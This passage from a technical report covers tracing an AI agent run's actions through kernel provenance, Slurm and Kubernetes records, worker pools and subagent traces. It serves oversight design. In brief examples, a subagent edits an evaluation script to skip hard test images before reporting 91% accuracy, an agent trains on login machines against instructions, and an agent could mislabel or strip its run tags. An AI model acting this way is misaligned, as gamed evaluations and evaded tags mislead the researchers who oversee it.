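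*Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) describes CamFlow, an attempt to make this kind of recording practical. Some of CamFlow's developers had worked on PASS and a later system, LPM, but stopped maintaining both because every new version of Linux required so much work. CamFlow changed nine existing kernel files, compared with 87 for PASS. Recording everything added 2% to the time needed to build the Linux kernel and 11% to the running time of a simulated mail server, and cut the throughput of one database operation by 22%.

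CamFlow can also record only what descends from a chosen file, user or control group, and a process or file can have any number of numeric labels. This might suit R-17 well. If the harness put each run in its own control group, CamFlow could in principle label everything that descends from the group without reading any model traffic. A schedule edited by two agents could have both labels, whereas AgentLoupe seems to keep only one per file. Nobody appears to have tested CamFlow on agents in this way.

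None of these older systems records prompts. *Layering in Provenance Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy, Braun and colleagues) had already criticised systems that record at a single level, such as system calls, because users think about their work at several levels. For an agent, one of those levels is the request to the model. AgentLoupe adds this level by starting each label from a prompt, so an investigator can trace a file's history back to readable text.

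### Dependency explosion

Label propagation can fail by spreading labels to nearly everything, so that a label no longer helps an investigator decide where to look. This problem, called *dependency explosion*, happens because a monitor that observes only system calls can't determine which of a process's inputs affected which of its outputs, so it has to treat every output as dependent on every earlier input.

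Suppose a conversion service on the researcher's workstation reads 100 web pages one after another and writes a PDF of each. R-17's results page is the 20th. The service takes label 88 when it opens that page, so every PDF from the 20th to the 100th gets the label. Only one of these 81 PDFs contains anything from R-17. If two separate processes then open each PDF and each writes five files, that adds 810 labelled files, of which at most ten could contain anything from R-17. The service still has the label the next night, so all 100 PDFs get it.

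Cui and colleagues' formula for their own monitor shows why the spread doesn't reverse:

τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t))

τ(t) is a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each process or file that has a mark at time t. C(t) contains the link that the latest event created, ⊗ carries marks along that link, and ∨ means "or". Once a process or file is marked, it stays marked for as long as it exists.

Early PASS users ran into a mild form of this. Muniswamy-Reddy, Holland and colleagues found `/bin/mount`, which attaches disks, in the ancestry of a file they had made with a simple sort command. The link was real, since a standard library read a table that `mount` had written, but it didn't help someone who wanted to know where the sorted data came from. They wrote a tool to remove such ancestors from the record.

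A file that many processes share can have a far larger effect. *Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics*, by Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar, gives the example of the file in which a shell saves its command history. Every new shell reads this file, which earlier shells have written to, so it appears to depend on all of them. An agent that runs commands through a shell could easily cause this file to be labelled on its first day.

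One remedy is to divide a long-running process into smaller pieces. *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, by Lee, Zhang and Xu, reconstructs an attack in which a user spent 29 minutes browsing the web and reading email, and during that time followed a link that installed a malicious program. An administrator later noticed the program running and tried to trace its source. The browser had made 225 network connections, only one of which had delivered the program. Lee and colleagues noticed that long-running programs such as browsers spend most of their time in a loop that handles one event after another, so they treated each pass through the loop as a separate unit. This reduced the provenance graph from 354 edges to 23 and kept the path to the phishing email that had started the attack.

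AgentLoupe does something similar when it starts a new chain for each independent prompt. If a harness stays open for a week, the effects of Friday's request don't inherit Monday's label. But the conversion service never sends a prompt to a model, so this rule would never give it a new label.

AgentLoupe also lets users set a time after which labels expire. For R-17, a six-hour expiry would remove the conversion service's label by morning, but it would also remove the one on `build_report.py` before 02:00.

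Hossain and colleagues let the labels on processes fade over time, but not the labels on files. Each label is a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 marks data as suspicious. A harmless process that reads suspicious data takes on its lower score, which then moves back towards 0.75. If the score covers half the remaining distance at each step (an illustrative rate), a process that reads a file scored 0.2 rises to 0.475 and then to about 0.61, which no longer counts as suspicious. The researchers combined this with a rule that weakens suspicion each time a harmless process writes a file. The two rules made their attack graphs 35 times smaller, and they report missing no significant attacker activity.

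Their scores measure suspicion and don't identify a run, but AgentLoupe could borrow the idea. If labels faded from processes and stayed on files, the scheduling service would lose label 88 during the evening, and Python would get it again when it opened `build_report.py`. The conversion service would recover too. A command written directly into the schedule would still be a problem, because the service might read it hours before running it, and the label could fade in between.

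Blacklists may work better than they sound. According to *ProHunter* (2026), over 99% of the processes, files and other items in one large dataset have fewer than ten links each, so much of the labels' spread should pass through a few very busy ones. But the scheduling service may well be one of them.

### Errors in the records themselves

Label propagation also depends on accurate records of who wrote and read what. In *Minding the Gap* (February 2026), Kimm, Mishra and Sekar checked a widely used public dataset of computer activity, collected with Linux audit for DARPA, the US defence research agency. They chose it because it was the most complete of its kind they had seen.

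The data contained 158,850 files and about 11,600 processes that the records didn't identify. A common cause is that recording begins after a program has started or opened its files. Later entries then give only the file's descriptor, with no earlier entry to match it to. The data also contained more than 2.5 million pipes, which carry data from one process to another, with no recorded reads or writes.

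The dataset also contained false links. If one user's program writes to a terminal and another user's program later reads from a terminal with the same name, data appears in the records to have passed between them. Kimm and colleagues counted about four billion possible paths through terminals and `/dev/null`, a special file that discards anything written to it.

This matters for AgentLoupe because scripts often use `/dev/null`. If AgentLoupe treats it like any other file, then once a command with label 88 discards its output there, nearly every program that opens `/dev/null` afterwards would get the label too. AgentLoupe presumably excludes it, although Bao and colleagues don't mention this. Agent-Warden tracks only regular files, so it excludes devices such as `/dev/null`.

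Kimm and colleagues' own system, Improv, repairs records as they arrive. When an entry refers to an unknown process or file, Improv looks it up in the running system before the information disappears. It also gives every event a sequence number, because the clocks on different processor cores differ slightly and a child process can seem to act before its parent has created it. In a test of ordinary file and process operations, an existing collector, eAudit, left 75 of 190 processes unidentified and put 1,560 of about 52,000 events out of order. Improv resolved all of them, and across three larger workloads it increased the average slowdown from 16.6% to 17.4%. These counts measure how many gaps Improv filled, which may differ from how many it filled correctly.

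Improv identifies a file by its inode, its device and a generation count. The count is useful because a file system can reuse a deleted file's inode number, much as the kernel reuses process numbers. If AgentLoupe's tables omit the count, a new file could inherit label 88 from a deleted one. Bao and colleagues say only that the tables use "resource identities".

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SherAgent*, studied more than 10,000 security alerts at a large internet company and found that lost data was one of the main reasons automated investigations failed. In one case, the chain of events was broken because no record showed Python running a malicious script. Their system recovered the link by finding the script's name and an earlier renaming in the recorded command lines. The same approach could work for R-17, since `build_report.py` appears in the transcript, in the schedule and in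 the command that runs at 02:00. A name match is weaker evidence than a label, but it can still be available when the label is lost.

### Reboots, copies and network storage

Bao and colleagues don't report testing what happens to a label when the machine restarts or a file moves, so what follows is inference from the design.

AgentLoupe keeps its labels in eBPF tables in the kernel's memory. If the workstation installed an update and restarted at midnight, the script and its schedule would survive, but the labels would probably be lost and the 02:00 task would run unlabelled. Cui and colleagues report the same limitation in their own monitor, which can also lose marks when the machine runs short of memory. AgentLoupe's log would still contain the afternoon's entries, so an investigator could search it for the process that wrote `build_report.py` and link the task to the agent by hand.

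A more durable solution is to store the label on disk as an *extended attribute*, a small piece of information that a file system keeps with a file. Cui and colleagues suggest this as future work, and CamFlow already uses extended attributes to mark the files it should track. Storing labels this way would be somewhat slower. A program that can change the attributes could also remove or forge a label, so the kernel would have to restrict write access to them.

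Copying a file on the same machine should usually preserve the label. The copying program takes label 88 when it opens the original and passes it to the copy when it writes. But some programs have the kernel duplicate the file directly, without an ordinary write. Bao and colleagues don't include this operation in their list of system calls, so the copy might end up without a label. Extended attributes wouldn't necessarily solve this, because many copying programs don't copy them unless the user requests it.

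Network storage is harder because each machine has its own kernel and its own tables. If the colleague's laptop opens the results page from a shared drive, the laptop has no record of label 88, even if it runs AgentLoupe too. PASS had the same problem with data from other computers. Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues called such history "opaque provenance" and had PASS record what it could, such as the file's source and a fingerprint of its contents. An investigator could use a fingerprint to match the laptop's copy to the page on the workstation, if nobody had edited it in between.

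CamFlow can follow data between machines if both run it. It gives every record a machine identifier. It also builds an identifier for each network packet from details that stay the same in transit, such as the addresses and the sequence number, so the sender's record matches the receiver's. Equipment that rewrites addresses breaks the exact match, and Pasquier and colleagues then compare contents, timing and approximate length instead.

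## A training job on a shared cluster: carrying the agent's identity through the scheduler

R-17's four training jobs run on machines in a shared cluster, and the workstation's process tree and file labels don't extend to those machines. The scheduler handles both the agent's request and the processes that later carry it out, so its records have to provide the link back to R-17. Most research clusters use the Slurm scheduler, according to *RASER* (2026), a paper on running agents under Slurm. Many other clusters use Kubernetes, which plays a similar role and runs programs in containers across a group of machines.

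### From the submission command to the compute node

Suppose the agent submits its third job, with a learning rate of 0.001, by running `sbatch --wrap "srun python train.py --lr 0.001"` on the workstation. The `sbatch` program turns the quoted text into a short shell script and sends it to Slurm's controller, a central service that manages the queue. The controller returns the job number, 5103, and `sbatch` exits immediately, even if the job then waits in the queue for hours. The *sbatch* manual page from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, describes this as normal.

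When a machine (a *node*) becomes free, the controller contacts the Slurm service on it, `slurmd`. This service starts a supervising process, which runs the script. The script's `srun` command then makes Slurm start Python as a *step*, a part of the job that Slurm tracks separately. Python runs under its own supervising process, so it isn't a descendant of the script.

The process tree on the workstation therefore ends at `sbatch`, and the tree on the node starts from a service that was running before R-17 began, so no parent link connects them. Timing doesn't help much either. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent ended its turn after each submission, and training then took minutes to days, often after a long wait in the queue.

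`sbatch` prints the job number, and the harness stores it in the transcript as the tool call's result. An investigator can therefore link the model call to job 5103 exactly, without a time window or a search for similar names. This fails if the agent runs a script that submits jobs and discards the output, or uses the option that suppresses the message. It also fails for any jobs that 5103 submits, because their numbers go by default to its output file, `slurm-5103.out`, and not to the transcript.

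### What Slurm's accounting record keeps

Slurm's `sacct` command shows one main accounting entry for each job and further entries for its steps, according to SchedMD. For job 5103, these would include the researcher's user name and ID, the project to charge, the submission, start and end times, the nodes, the working folder and the exit code. There are also fields for comments and for an accounting label called the *wckey*, but no standard field for an agent run.

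A job number may not be unique. If an administrator resets the numbering, 5103 can later refer to a different job. According to Debian's copy of the manual, `sacct` returns the most recent job with a given number unless the user asks for duplicates, and the submission time distinguishes jobs that share a number. Another cluster could also have a job 5103. *Diamond Agent* (2026) describes an agent that submits work to several supercomputers, each of which keeps its own accounts. The harness should therefore store the cluster's name and the submission time with the job number.

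One job number can also cover several attempts. If a node fails during training, Slurm can put the job back in the queue and run its script from the beginning under the same number. If the agent retries with a new `sbatch` command, the new job gets its own number. Agents seem to resubmit jobs often. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) found that 10.3% of agents' jobs on a Harvard cluster were cancelled, compared with 2.3% of people's, and that most cancelled jobs were followed by a new submission. If R-17 had tried 0.001 six times, its transcript could list six jobs without making clear which one produced the final model. Writing the job number into the model's file name would identify the right job.

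### Jobs under the researcher's account

The entry for job 5103 looks the same as one for a job the researcher submitted by hand, because `sbatch` runs under the researcher's account and sends the controller no information about who chose the command.

*PegasusAI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a web platform on which agents build and run scientific workflows. Each user gets a separate environment and a fresh scheduler credential at the start of a session, and every agent in that environment uses that credential. The platform deliberately has no shared account for agents, so the facility can attribute each job to a real user and limit the agent to that user's privileges.

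This identifies the researcher but not R-17. The platform offers five coding agents, and all of those in one user's environment would share a user number and credential. Their tool calls could distinguish them, but the platform collects the arguments of those calls centrally only if the user has agreed, which is a reasonable protection of privacy. If a user has not agreed, the facility would need that user's own transcripts to find out which agent submitted a job.

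Zheng, Marthen and colleagues had the same problem when they measured agents' use of the Harvard cluster from 7 July to 1 August 2026. Agents and people shared accounts, so the researchers examined processes on the login nodes, where users type their commands. They counted a process as an agent's if it descended from a known harness, and as a person's if it descended from a terminal with no agent above it, and they excluded all other processes.

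Users who ran agents made up 19.5% of the observed users. The paper's abstract attributes 55.8% of job submissions to these users, which would include jobs they submitted by hand, but the main text attributes that share to the agents themselves. If the abstract is right, the agents' own share was lower.

The method is better suited to measuring a whole cluster than to tracing one job. The monitor took snapshots five times a second, so it could miss a command as short as `sbatch`. Zheng, Marthen and colleagues argue that this shouldn't bias their results. That may be true of the totals, but the method can't trace a job it missed. It would miss all of R-17's jobs, because R-17's harness runs `sbatch` on the workstation and starts no process on a login node.

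An investigator could also match the command in the transcript with the one in the job record. Among about 7.1 million jobs in the Harvard data, 88,588 shared a script name with another user's job, but only 1,354 shared an entire submission line, so the full line is much better evidence than the script name. However, these counts compare different users, and two agents working for the same researcher are more likely to issue identical commands.

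Zheng, Marthen and colleagues conclude that clusters should treat agents as users in their own right, but little has been published on schedulers that do this. RASER runs agents inside Slurm as job arrays, so each agent presumably has its own place in the array, but this identifies an agent only if it runs on the cluster. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a signed policy to an agent's Slurm job number. Neither RASER nor this paper appears to add a field for the agent run to Slurm's own record.

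### The same jobs in Kubernetes

*HyProv* (2025), a paper on provenance for scientific workflows, notes that Kubernetes and Slurm produce records independently, and that these records often remain separate from other parts of the system.

On Kubernetes, R-17 would describe each training job in an object called a Job and send it to the API server, which receives all requests to the cluster. If an administrator has turned on the audit log, the entry for this request contains the time, the Job's name and the authenticated user name, which would again be the researcher's.

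A background program called a *controller* then detects the new Job and creates a *pod*, a group of one or more containers that run together on a node. The controller has its own account, so the audit entry for the pod contains the controller's name. For a nightly task, the agent creates a CronJob, one controller creates a Job from it every night, and another creates a pod from that Job. If an investigator looks only at the pod's creation, the pod appears to be the cluster's own work.

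*Owner references* connect these objects. The pod's record contains the name and unique identifier of its Job, and the Job's record contains those of the CronJob. An investigator can follow these references to the CronJob and then find the researcher's original request in the audit log. But the references are deleted along with the objects. By default, Kubernetes keeps only the last three successful Jobs from a CronJob, so the first night's Job is gone after four successful nights. The audit log would still contain that Job's owner reference if it was set to record complete objects rather than just names and times.

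A *label*, a short name and value such as `agent-run: R-17`, can also identify the run. For the pod to carry the label, the harness has to set it in the pod template inside the Job, because Kubernetes doesn't copy the Job's own labels to the pod.

If the training program creates another Job, it normally does so under a *service account*, which is an account for software. Many pods may share that account, but recent versions of Kubernetes can also record which pod used the credential. An investigator could then trace the new Job to the pod that requested it, and then to the label, if the log or another record still contains the pod's labels.

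PegasusAI Studio has a similar gap at the start of a session. A component of JupyterHub, the software that manages user sessions, creates each user's pod. Kubernetes presumably records JupyterHub as the creator, so the facility also needs JupyterHub's records to identify the user.

### Where to put the run identifier

Asking the model to tag its jobs is the least reliable option. In the long-horizon case study, the instructions prohibited the agent from training on the login machines, but it did so once. The researchers then added a wrapper script that rejected training commands outside a Slurm job. A harness can enforce tagging in the same way.

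The simplest method is an environment variable, a named setting that a process passes to its children. The harness sets `AGENT_RUN=R-17` before it starts the shell. Slurm copies the environment of `sbatch` to the job by default, so `train.py` and any job that 5103 submits get the variable. A command with `--export=NONE` drops it. According to SchedMD's manual, Slurm always passes on variables whose names begin with `SLURM_`, so the job should still get a variable with a name such as `SLURM_AGENT_RUN`. However, any program in the job can change the variable for itself and its children, and Slurm doesn't normally store the environment in its accounting database.

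The harness could instead use an environment variable to set the wckey, which does go into the accounting record. `sbatch` uses the variable's value over one in the script, but a value on the command line overrides both. This would tag every job R-17 submits through `sbatch` without changing the agent's commands, and any jobs submitted from within those jobs would inherit the setting. Slurm ignores wckeys unless the administrator has turned them on.

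A job comment is easier to read. The harness could add `--comment=R-17` to each submission, but Slurm saves the comment in the accounting database only if the administrator has enabled this. The user can also change the comment, even after the job has ended. A job doesn't pass its comment to the jobs it submits.

An administrator can make the tag harder to remove with a submission plug-in, a small program that runs inside the controller. According to SchedMD's *Job Submit Plugin API*, the controller calls it for every submission, whichever command the user chose. The plug-in can reject a job or change its settings, so it could read `AGENT_RUN` and copy the value to the administrator's comment, which an ordinary user can't clear. This gives cluster jobs a point for recording provenance, although Zheng, Marthen and colleagues write that agents' direct use of the shell and scheduler leaves "no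 natural point" for it.

Of Slurm's submission commands, only `sbatch` sends the environment to the plug-in, so the administrator would need a second plug-in on the machines where users run `srun` and `salloc`. A more serious problem is that Slurm authenticates the user but not the run name, so an agent could falsely label a job R-16. The plug-in could check the name against a remote list of active runs, but SchedMD warns that a slow script blocks most other work in the controller. A signed tag would be quicker to check, but the harness would have to keep the signing key away from the agent.

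According to SchedMD, Slurm's `sacctmgr` command can also change a job's wckey and both kinds of comment later. A laboratory that expects disputes about responsibility should therefore also record each submission in a separate log that the agent's account can't change.

In Kubernetes, an *admission controller* can do the plug-in's work. It receives a request after the API server has authenticated the user and can add a label before the server stores the object. It should label the pod template when R-17 creates the Job, because the later request to create the pod comes from the Job controller and no longer contains the researcher's name.

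The last option is a separate user account for the agent. Its user ID would appear in Slurm's accounting records, in kernel records and as the owner of new files, and any further jobs would normally have it too. But creating an account for each run would take a lot of administrative work. If all of a researcher's agents share one account, an investigator still needs a tag to identify R-17. The facility must also record which researcher is responsible for the account and give the agent access to the necessary files.

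| Place for the identifier | Who can change it | Automatic retry | Job array | Jobs submitted by the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | Programs in the job, for themselves and their children | Kept | In every task | Inherited unless the new job has a clean environment |
| Slurm comment | The user, even after the job has ended | Kept | In every task | Lost unless the script adds it again |
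| wckey, set through the environment | The user, at submission or while the job waits | Kept | In every task | Inherited unless the environment is clean or the command line overrides it |
| Administrator's comment, from a plug-in | Privileged users, although the submitter supplies the run name | Kept | In every task | Added again if the plug-in receives the variable |
| Kubernetes pod label | Anyone allowed to edit the pod | Copied to the replacement pod | In every pod | Lost unless the program or an admission controller adds it again |
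| Separate account | Administrators | Kept | In every task | Kept if the new job uses the same account |

A job array runs several jobs from one submission. R-17 could have submitted its four learning-rate jobs this way, with one tag for all four, but an investigator would then need both the job number and the array index to identify a particular one.

### Joining the run to a file or connection

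Once a job has a reliable tag, an investigator can connect R-17 to individual events on the node. Slurm helps by putting each job in its own control group. The group's path contains the job and step numbers, according to Debian's copy of Slurm's control-group guide. A real path in SchedMD's *Ticket 22449* also identifies the individual task.

Suppose 5103 writes its best model to a shared folder. With invented details, the records fit together like this:

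| Record | Entry | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| R-17's transcript, or the job's tag | Job 5103 | The accounting entry |
| Slurm accounting | Job 5103, node `c14`, 15:40 to 16:25 | The node and period to search |
| Control groups on `c14` | `slurmstepd.scope/job_5103/step_0/user/task_0`, group identifier 48211 | Kernel events in that group |
| Kernel monitor on `c14` | 16:24:51, process 30977, group 48211, writes `/shared/models/best.pt` | The file |

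A connection to an outside server would have the same group identifier and could be traced in the same way. For an event *e* on node *n* at time *t*, the rule is:

run(*e*) = tag(*j*), if the event's group path contains job *j*, *n* ∈ nodes(*j*) and start(*j*) ≤ *t* ≤ end(*j*)

The node and time conditions prevent confusion if Slurm reuses a job number or runs the job again. An investigator can also work backwards from a damaged file to the job, the run and, if the transcript contains the job number, the model call that submitted the job. The user number alone wouldn't identify the job, because jobs 5103 and 5104 might run on the same node under the same account.

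The group identifier is probably the weakest link. The eBPF programs in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) record it with each event, along with the process number, user number and program name. But an identifier such as 48211 means little by itself, so the monitor must also save the corresponding path before Slurm removes the group at the end of the job. Slurm can also list a job's process numbers while it is running, according to SchedMD's *Control Group in Slurm*. However, a group can exist after its job has ended. Ticket 22449 describes groups that remained after their jobs had died and had to be removed manually.

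Li, Niu and colleagues built AEGIS, a system that implements much of this join. A service on each node uses eBPF to record file openings, network connections and program starts. It sends a signed summary to a central verifier, once a second by default, and the verifier checks the events against the policy attached to the job number. The verifier also combines events from different nodes, so it can detect when one agent writes a file that another soon reads.

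The file evidence has gaps. AEGIS records a request to open a file as the system call begins, before the kernel accepts or rejects it. It counts the bytes each process writes, but the total doesn't show which file received them. To establish that 5103 changed `best.pt`, a monitor would have to record successful writes and connect each one to its file.

The tests don't show whether the join works across a busy cluster. The complete recording system was tested on one node with 256 processor cores, and the results for larger numbers of agents come from controlled simulations. AEGIS also treats the agent as a Slurm job, but R-17's harness runs on the workstation, so somebody would have to create a policy for each of the four training jobs and connect them to the run separately.

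Recording every file operation could significantly slow training jobs that read many small images. In tests that repeated one kind of system call continuously, AEGIS made reads take 28.3% longer, file openings 24.0% longer and connections about 4% longer. Li, Niu and colleagues describe these figures as pessimistic upper limits, because ordinary programs also spend time computing. A laboratory that mainly wants to know which files a job changed could choose not to record reads.

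### Worker pools that serve many callers

The join is reliable only if everything in a job belongs to the run that submitted it. That isn't the case in a worker pool, where long-lived processes accept tasks from many callers.

A pool of workers can hide individual tasks from the scheduler underneath it, as in PegasusAI Studio. Its agents send jobs to HTCondor, a scheduler that assigns them to available workers. Some workers are pods in Kubernetes, which records each pod but not the jobs inside it. Users can also lease nodes from a Slurm cluster and add them to the pool. In the first live test of such leasing, all 31 steps of a workflow ran on nodes leased from the Expanse supercomputer. Slurm's accounts would show the lease but not the steps, which would be in HTCondor's records. Only the user who leased the nodes can run jobs on them, so Slurm's record still identifies the user whose jobs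 ran there.

Attribution is harder when a whole laboratory shares a pool of worker processes. Suppose another agent run, R-12, started a pool on Monday as job 4800. The pool uses Ray, an open-source system for spreading Python programs across machines. R-17 sends its training tasks to this pool, so there are no jobs 5101 to 5104. The worker processes descend from Ray's service on the node and belong to job 4800's control group. The join would therefore attribute R-17's models to R-12, even if every record were accurate.

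The pool can prevent this by logging the caller, worker process, start time and end time of each task. Suppose worker 7310 runs a task for R-17 from 15:02 to 15:04 and one for R-21 from 15:05 to 15:09. A file the worker writes at 15:03 belongs to R-17. But if R-17's task leaves a thread running that writes another file at 15:06, that file would be wrongly attributed to R-21. Times also can't be used to identify the caller if one worker handles several tasks at once. The worker would then have to pass the caller's identifier to the monitor with each operation, much as Anand proposes for tool servers.

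Separate worker processes are more reliable. Ray normally starts different workers for tasks with different environment settings, so setting `AGENT_RUN` in the environment of R-17's tasks should also keep them apart from R-21's. It wouldn't separate calls to an existing *actor*, a worker that keeps its data in memory and can serve several programs. The pool would need to start an actor for each run or record every call. Starting another process adds negligible time to a 45-minute training task, but with thousands of calls that each take a fraction of a second, it could remove much of the pool's advantage, and a detailed call log may be better.

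## A delegated subagent: recording who asked whom to act

A worker pool has to record which run made each call. A subagent chooses its own actions, so an investigator also needs to know what the first agent asked it to do. R-17's subagent changed the evaluation script, `evaluate.py`, before reporting 91% accuracy. Suppose the researcher later finds that the edited script skips the hardest test images, and wants to know whether R-17 asked for this or the subagent decided on it alone.

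### What the subagent receives and returns

According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a Claude Code subagent normally receives its own system prompt (standing instructions for the model), a task message written by the main agent, the project's instruction files and some details of the working folder. It doesn't receive the earlier conversation or the files the main agent has read, unless it is a *fork*, which inherits the conversation. If the researcher told R-17 at noon not to touch the evaluation script, a subagent that isn't a fork would have that instruction only if R-17 repeated it or an instruction file contained it. The task message is therefore the best evidence of what R-17 asked for.

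The main agent gets back only the subagent's final message, and even that may not be an exact copy of what the subagent wrote. Since version 2.1.210, Claude Code has added backslashes to text that imitates its own system messages and placed a warning line above some reports. A search for the subagent's exact words could therefore fail.

Timing can also mislead an investigator. Subagents now run in the background by default, so their reports arrive in a later turn. Anthropic says that before version 2.1.211, the main agent sometimes reported results for a subagent that hadn't finished. If the main agent says "the subagent found 91% accuracy" in a transcript from an older version, that result might not have come from the subagent.

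OpenAI's *Subagents* describes a similar arrangement in Codex. Each subagent works in its own agent thread, a separate conversation that the user can open. Codex waits for all the requested results and returns them in one combined response, which may not show which subagent did what. Subagents inherit any approval settings the user changed during the session and the parent agent's sandbox policy, which limits what they can do on the machine.

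### Finding the subagent's transcript

Claude Code keeps each subagent's transcript in a separate file, in a `subagents` folder under the main session. Summarising the main conversation doesn't affect these files, but Claude Code deletes them after 30 days by default.

The blog post *Inside the subagent trace file* describes a second, much smaller file beside each transcript. The smaller file contains the identifier of the tool call that started the subagent. R-17's own record lacks a link to the subagent's transcript, but an investigator can take the identifier from R-17's transcript, find the small file that contains it and open the subagent's transcript next to it.

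OpenAI's Codex guide doesn't give a location for subagents' transcripts. The reference for *Codex.Subagents*, a Codex SDK module that lets other programs work with Codex, describes an explicit link between parent and child threads and a function that lists a thread's children.

Following these links takes longer when subagents start their own subagents. Claude Code allows five levels of subagents below the main conversation, which receives only the top-level subagent's summary. Codex allows one level by default.

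A subagent can also receive new instructions after it has finished. In Claude Code, a message from the main agent starts a new run with the same identifier and the full earlier conversation. The user can also type directly into a subagent's transcript. The tool call that started the evaluator may therefore not have led to the edit, so an investigator also has to check the messages just before the edit.

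The process tree can't replace these links if the agents share a process, a problem that AgentSight's test with six subagents didn't resolve. If process 2100 runs both R-17 and the evaluator, a shell started for either agent has 2100 as its parent, and an edit made with the harness's own editing tool comes from 2100 itself. The harness can tell the agents apart because it handles their requests, but it has to record which agent made each request.

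### Traces and spans

*Distributed tracing* builds on the request identifiers that large web services pass from server to server. A *trace* covers all the work that follows from a request and has its own identifier. A *span* is one piece of that work, with a start time, an end time, an identifier and the identifier of its *parent span*, the piece of work that caused it. When one program calls another, it passes on the trace identifier and the identifier of its current span, usually in a short line of text called `traceparent`. The second program records that span as the parent of its own span.

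OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for these records, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents. Honeycomb, which sells software for viewing traces, lists the main operation names: `invoke_agent` for a call to an agent, `execute_tool` for a tool call and `chat` for a model call.

For R-17's evaluation, with invented numbers and the earlier work left out, the tree might look like this:

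```
Trace 7c1e
01  invoke_agent R-17
    02  chat                        requests the subagent
    03  execute_tool agent          "evaluate the four models"
        04  invoke_agent evaluator
            05  chat                requests the edit
            06  execute_tool edit   changes evaluate.py
            07  chat                requests the test
            08  execute_tool shell  runs evaluate.py
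                09  evaluate.py     writes the scores
```

The edit is span 06, and its parent is span 04, so the evaluator made the edit, not R-17. Following the parent links up through 03 leads to R-17's request. However, the model call that requested the edit is span 05, which is beside 06 in the tree, not above it. To link the two, an investigator needs the tool call's identifier or must rely on the order of events.

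Claude Code arranges its spans in much this way. Anthropic says a subagent's model and tool calls appear under the parent's tool span, so the whole delegation chain forms one trace. But Claude Code uses its own span names, such as `claude_code.tool`, so a search for `execute_tool` would miss them. According to Docker's *OpenTelemetry Tracing*, Docker's agent uses the common conventions and records hand-offs to subagents. Tracing is optional in both products, and Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists Claude Code's tracing as a beta feature. R-17 will have no span tree unless someone turned tracing on before it started.

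The common conventions are changing too. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has the status "Development". It recommends marking a model call as `CLIENT` if the model usually runs in a different process, and allows `INTERNAL` if it runs in the same one. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that version 1.41 introduced the same distinction for calls to agents. This could help an investigator, because a `CLIENT` span suggests that another process may have its own records.

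### Where the tree breaks

Span 09 appears only if the harness gives `traceparent` to the shell, the shell passes it on, and `evaluate.py` contains code that reads it and reports a span. Most scripts contain no such code. Without it, the tree ends at span 08 and is incomplete but correct.

A program that does its own tracing but doesn't receive the identifier causes more confusion, because it starts a new trace and its work looks unrelated to R-17. Whether this happens can depend on small programming details. GitHub's *Built-in telemetry support* explains how developers connect their own programs to its Copilot agent. In Python, Go and .NET, the software adds the identifier to outgoing requests automatically once the developer has set up tracing, but GitHub also shows an example in which the developer has to supply a function for this. When the agent calls a tool written in Go, the developer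 has to use the supplied trace information as the parent of any new spans, whereas in Python this happens automatically.

Suppose the evaluator also asks an agent on another team's server to check the scores. If the request doesn't contain the identifier, or the server ignores it, R-17's trace ends at the call and the other agent's trace begins with no parent. An investigator could match the two traces by time and content, but the match would be uncertain if the server handles many similar requests. Even if the identifier arrives, the investigator still has to search both teams' records, because neither team's system necessarily holds the whole tree.

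R-17 could write its trace identifier into the nightly task's schedule line, but the trace would then grow every night for as long as the task exists. It is more natural to start a new trace each night and record separately that the task always runs under the permission the researcher gave R-17.

### Recording authority separately from cause

Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, call this kind of permission a *delegation*, meaning a lasting authorisation that a user or service gives an agent, independent of any one trace. They argue that investigators can't generally reconstruct delegations from ordinary logs and traces.

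Let *E* be the set of recorded events, *R*causal the links showing which event caused which, and attr the details of each event, such as its time, user and tool. Let *D* be the set of delegations and *R*auth the relation that assigns each event to its delegation. Ordinary records keep only part of this:

F(*E*, *R*causal, attr, *D*, *R*auth) = (*E*, *R*causal, attr)

For any two events and two delegations, F gives the same output whether the first event is assigned to the first delegation and the second event to the second, or the other way round. Nobody can therefore tell from the output which assignment is right.

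The proof is sound but depends almost entirely on its assumption that none of the recorded details reveal the delegation. A transcript with the researcher's request and R-17's task message often does reveal it. The paper's first illustration fails to show that grouping events by trace and by tool gives different results. Of its six events, those in one trace are exactly those that used Google Drive, so the two groupings are the same. A later example does show a difference. One agent reads two documents, searches a chat channel, posts a draft there and writes a report, with a separate trace for each action. Grouping by time gives one task, by tool two, and by trace five.

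Mishra and Sharad derive four requirements for records that would settle such cases:

| Requirement | What it means | For the edit to `evaluate.py` |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent delegation context | Every event has a lasting delegation identifier | The edit has identifier D2 |
| Authority separate from cause | A delegation can cover several traces, and a trace can contain several delegations | The record has a field for D2 and another for trace 7c1e |
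| Closure over re-delegation | The record links each delegation to the one it came from, so that a search can include all its descendants | D2 has D1, the researcher's original request, as its parent |
| Common action vocabulary | Different tools use the same few verbs, at least read, write, share and invoke | The action is "write" and the resource is `evaluate.py` |

A session identifier doesn't meet these requirements, because one delegation can lead to several sessions and a plain identifier doesn't show which delegation came from which.

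Now suppose a colleague maintains the evaluation script and has to approve any change to it. The colleague approves the subagent's edit, which creates a third delegation, D3, and the edit's identifier becomes D3 instead of D2:

| Event | Trace | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| R-17 submits the training jobs | 7c1e | D1, from the researcher |
| The subagent reads the four models | 7c1e | D2, from D1 |
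| The subagent edits `evaluate.py` | 7c1e | D3, from the colleague |
| The nightly task overwrites the results page | A new trace | D1, from the researcher |

A search for trace 7c1e finds the first three events but misses the nightly task. A search for D1 and its descendants finds the nightly task but misses the edit, even though R-17's request led to it. An investigator needs both searches to find everything R-17 caused and establish who authorised each part.

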